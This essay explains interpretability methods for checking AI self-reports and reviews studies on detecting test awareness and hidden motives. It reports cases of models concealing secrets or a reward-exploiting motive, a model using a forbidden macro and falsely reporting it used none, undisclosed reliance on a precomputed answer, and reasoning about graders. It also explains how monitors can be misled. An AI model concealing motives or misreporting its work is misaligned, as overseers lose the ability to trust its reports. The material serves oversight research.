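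An AI developer can remove confidential information from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of material they cannot see.

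## Interpretability methods for checking a self-report

Access to a model's activations only helps an evaluator who can interpret them. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test and afterwards says it did not think anyone was testing it. To check this, the evaluator needs a reading of the model's internal state that does not depend on the model's answer, and evidence that such readings are usually accurate. To explain the model's behaviour by that state, they also need evidence that the state affected the behaviour.

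An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to meeting all three requirements. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had mislabelled the feature, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses this experiment as its benchmark for a good explanation, but notes that such an analysis takes a lot of human work for every prompt. Newer methods produce readings much faster, but without a test of this kind.

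### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe takes the least computation of any method for reading a model's internal state. Its simplicity leaves little room for fabrication, but someone has to choose the question in advance and collect labelled examples. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep different words secret, and linear probes identified the words almost perfectly. But activations from each copy appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge.

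A sparse autoencoder does not need a question in advance. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activations have dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

rebuilt activation = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation (zero or more), and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

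‖activation − rebuilt activation‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 1.8 × (1, 0) + 2.4 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 4.2, and it also equals 3 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 3. Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is lower for the second, which has only one active feature.

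The features are unlabeled at first, so a person or a language model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and writes a label for what those texts have in common. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that usually occurs with the feature rather than what the feature does.

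Even a feature with a good label may matter little to the model's behaviour. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Using a sparse autoencoder, Munigety found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name. But with fifteen of them removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively also tended to have less effect on the output. An evaluator who sees a feature labelled "deception" become active can't assume that it is driving the behaviour.

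### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activation vectors from the model under study and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether a review is positive. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the vector from the other model, the oracle continues with

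h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to have the same norm as h. If h has a norm of 10 and v has a norm of 50, the formula shrinks v to a fifth of its original size.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In training, it uses activations recorded during a conversation to answer questions about the system prompt, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the tokens just before or after the activations it receives. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

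An oracle could do well on such questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and an overseer who already has the transcript would learn nothing new from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on secrets that were absent from the text. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each been trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, the oracle did worse than a simpler method, which was to start a user's message with words such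 as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models answered such questions with over 80% accuracy when asked directly, so asking a model can work much better than reading its activations if it is willing to answer truthfully.

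### When an oracle is guessing

Oracles produce an answer even when the activations don't contain the information. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave four oracles 6,000 secret-word questions each and tested several ways of telling good answers from bad ones. They used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any hints.

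When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, an oracle almost always gave a high number. One oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right. These ratings are themselves self-reports, so using an oracle to check another model's self-reports can mean relying on another self-report that may be inaccurate.

The oracles' output probabilities were much more informative. When an oracle wrote its answer freely, it was right 22% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. When Torrielli and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to each of the 20 possible words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%, and the most confident half of the answers were right at least 90% of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of possible answers, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question repeatedly and using the level of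 agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence.

Filtering answers by whether repeated samples agree works well. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

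Bauer and colleagues also tried to make oracles less vague. They replaced the questions about system prompts with questions about a model's own reasoning. A language model split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one and made some smaller adjustments. Together, these changes raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a new benchmark where guessing scores zero. Its answers still often include made-up details, and extra training on narrow tasks did not make it better than simple linear probes. In many settings a person can learn as much by reading the chain of thought, so Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it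 down.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on the suspect model read it less accurately than one trained on the original model. When fine-tuned copies of Qwen gave hints about their secret words, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. When the copies refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. An oracle may learn to leave out a word that is present throughout training because the word can't help it tell one answer from another. If an oracle trained on a suspect model reports nothing unusual, that is weak evidence that the model contains no secret.

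### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's inner states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average of

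‖h − ĥ‖²

If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers compare the average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation:

variance explained = 1 − average error ÷ average error of guessing the mean

If the errors were 0.08 and 0.4, the NLA would explain 80% of the variance. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward for a smaller error.

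The reconstruction target does not require the description to be readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This step alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and the main training raises this to 60% to 80%. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style. The descriptions read like an account of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained to imitate such accounts.

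The researchers tested whether the two parts had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. As training progressed, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew something that the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training helps, but not that the descriptions reveal anything that couldn't be learned from the text.

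Another experiment tested whether the descriptions were connected to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

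### An audit with a known answer

The most practical test was an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent then had to find out why the model behaved so oddly.

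According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

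This is an improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA trained about two-thirds of the way through the network included some of the habits but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA provided no benefit.

Auditors may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs built for four open models to study fine-tuned versions of them. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text, then had the NLA's verbalizer describe the difference. These descriptions revealed the secret word in most of the models that had learned to conceal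 one. The method was worse than the best specialised methods at identifying what harmful training had changed, but better than one that used only the model's outputs. An NLA that has never been trained on the suspect model might also avoid blind spots like those in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles.

### Descriptions that identify an activation without explaining it

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

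The verbalizer is also a complete language model with its own knowledge. Given an activation from a staged blackmail scenario, it might infer that the scenario looks staged, even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They suggest that this is less likely than when asking the original model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives only a single activation, not the whole conversation.

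*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the more basic objection that training rewards a description for singling out an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this point. If a verbalizer swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in its descriptions, and its reconstructor made the same swap when reading them, the rebuilt vectors and the score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. A good reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a description is true.

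Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, nearly as much as a standard NLA (70%), but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation and several false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the transcript. The score measures how much the evidence helped:

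gain = (ranking score − score with shuffled evidence) ÷ (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

The gain is the improvement over the judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, if the judge scores 0.60 with that evidence and 0.65 with the right description, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or about 12%. The descriptions produced a gain of about 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% when the judge had the transcript. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

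The transcript was certain to do better in this comparison, because it was used to decide which account was true. It matters more to an overseer whether the descriptions reveal facts that the transcript does not contain. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. Activation oracles also fell short of the probe. These results come from two fairly small models, and the test uses one activation at a time, whereas Anthropic's auditors look for themes that recur over many tokens. Still, they are the best evidence so far that a description can leave out the cause an overseer is looking for, even when a simpler tool can find it.

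### Tests closer to an auditor's work

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed tests designed to resemble auditing tasks. All of them use Qwen3-8B.

In the most encouraging test, Qwen had to judge the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. It worked either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text, and was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking the question. An outside reading of a model's activations can therefore recover information that the model has but fails to report when asked directly. The gap may be smaller in better models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

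Another test gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and Qwen sometimes invented a record without admitting it. NLA descriptions of the invented passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", and a judge flagged only about 1% of the descriptions from honest transcripts. The results varied too much between training runs to compare NLAs.

The NLA's descriptions were less successful at revealing what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they checked whether it would have answered correctly without the mark. A judge then tried to work out from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance improved early in training, but neither more training nor a better design raised it further.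 Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen, Ong and others, in which several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's linear probe did find some information of this kind, though in different models.

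Their improved NLA gives the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. A short final stage of training also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The new version did better on most tests and made substantially more accurate statements about the text. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

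The judge in this final stage ignores any claim it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The training therefore doesn't directly make those claims more accurate, although auditors need them most. Better reconstruction doesn't ensure accuracy either. After the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, the NLA became worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even as its reconstructions kept improving.

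Another obstacle is that an NLA can write about 500 tokens for every activation, so auditors can read its output for only parts of a long transcript. Averaging activations over many tokens reduces the amount of text. In the clerical tasks, it also made invented records easier to detect, as long as the average did not extend beyond the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because their signal was mostly at the start of the model's reply.

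### What audits of Claude have found

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Claude chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

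To measure this more widely, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged any of them. They found signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although Claude never expressed any suspicion there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. The last figure is an important check on false positives, because a single flagged description is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 22% of transcripts by chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

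Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is in a test, so the researchers looked for changes in the expected direction:

- The measure was usually higher on tests than on real use.
- It rose when they steered Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered away from it.
- When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise.

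*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these results show that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but objects that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would probably change in the same way. The descriptions also missed some clear cases. On the blackmail test, they indicated awareness less often than Claude's own written reasoning did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. None of the three comparisons tests whether suspicion made Claude behave well.

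Audits have also found signs that models think about how they will be graded. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLA descriptions sometimes suggested that it was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Bazzani and Mossing, who mention this finding, describe no separate check of it, so their account alone doesn't rule out that the verbalizer invented the grader. In an earlier case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) that its instructions forbade, and set a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The code shows that the statement was false, but only the description suggests whom the model meant to mislead.

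Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reasoning about rewards more directly in Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This is good evidence that the internal state influenced the choice, though the vector may have acted like a new instruction rather than changing a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

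In the best-corroborated case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. The researchers then traced the computation with features from a sparse autoencoder and found the same thing. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while Claude read the problem, influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using an NLA to find a possible explanation, then testing it with a slower method.

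### Working through a check

How much a reading should change an evaluator's mind depends on how common the state is. Suppose 10,000 times a model says that it did not think it was being tested, and in 2% of those cases it did. A detector catches 90% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others:

real cases caught = 200 × 0.90 = 180

false alarms = 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

share of alarms that are right = 180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

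Nearly three out of four alarms are wrong, even though the detector sounds accurate. If the state were present in 26% of cases, about 86% of alarms would be correct. The state is present in only 20 of the 9,330 cases without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers its probability from 2% to about 0.2%.

Now suppose the evaluator adds a second method with the same error rates, and that the two methods make their mistakes independently.

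| When the evaluator acts | Real cases caught, out of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method raises an alarm, and there is no other | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Both methods raise an alarm | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Either method raises an alarm | 198 | about 956 | 17% |

Requiring both alarms makes an accusation much more reliable but misses 38 real cases instead of 20. Acting on either alarm misses only two but produces almost twice as many false alarms. A company might prefer to act on either alarm when choosing which transcripts a person should read, but would want both methods to agree when deciding whether to withdraw a model.

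These gains depend on the two methods making independent errors. If both react to artificial wording, the second might repeat 40% of the first one's false alarms. There would then be 196 joint false alarms, and only 45% of all joint alarms would be correct (162 ÷ 358). An activation oracle and an NLA could easily share errors, since both are usually copies of the model under study. A linear probe fitted to known cases would be a better second check on an NLA, as would comparing the model's behaviour before and after someone makes the prompt more realistic.

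Evaluators also need to measure the 90% and 5% rates on cases where they know the truth, and they have no such cases for a model's belief that it is being tested. They can create substitutes, for instance by telling a model outright that it is in a test, but the detector may perform differently when the model has inferred this on its own. Even a correct alarm would show only that the model's denial was false. To find out whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, evaluators would have to rerun the task with the suspicion suppressed and compare the results.
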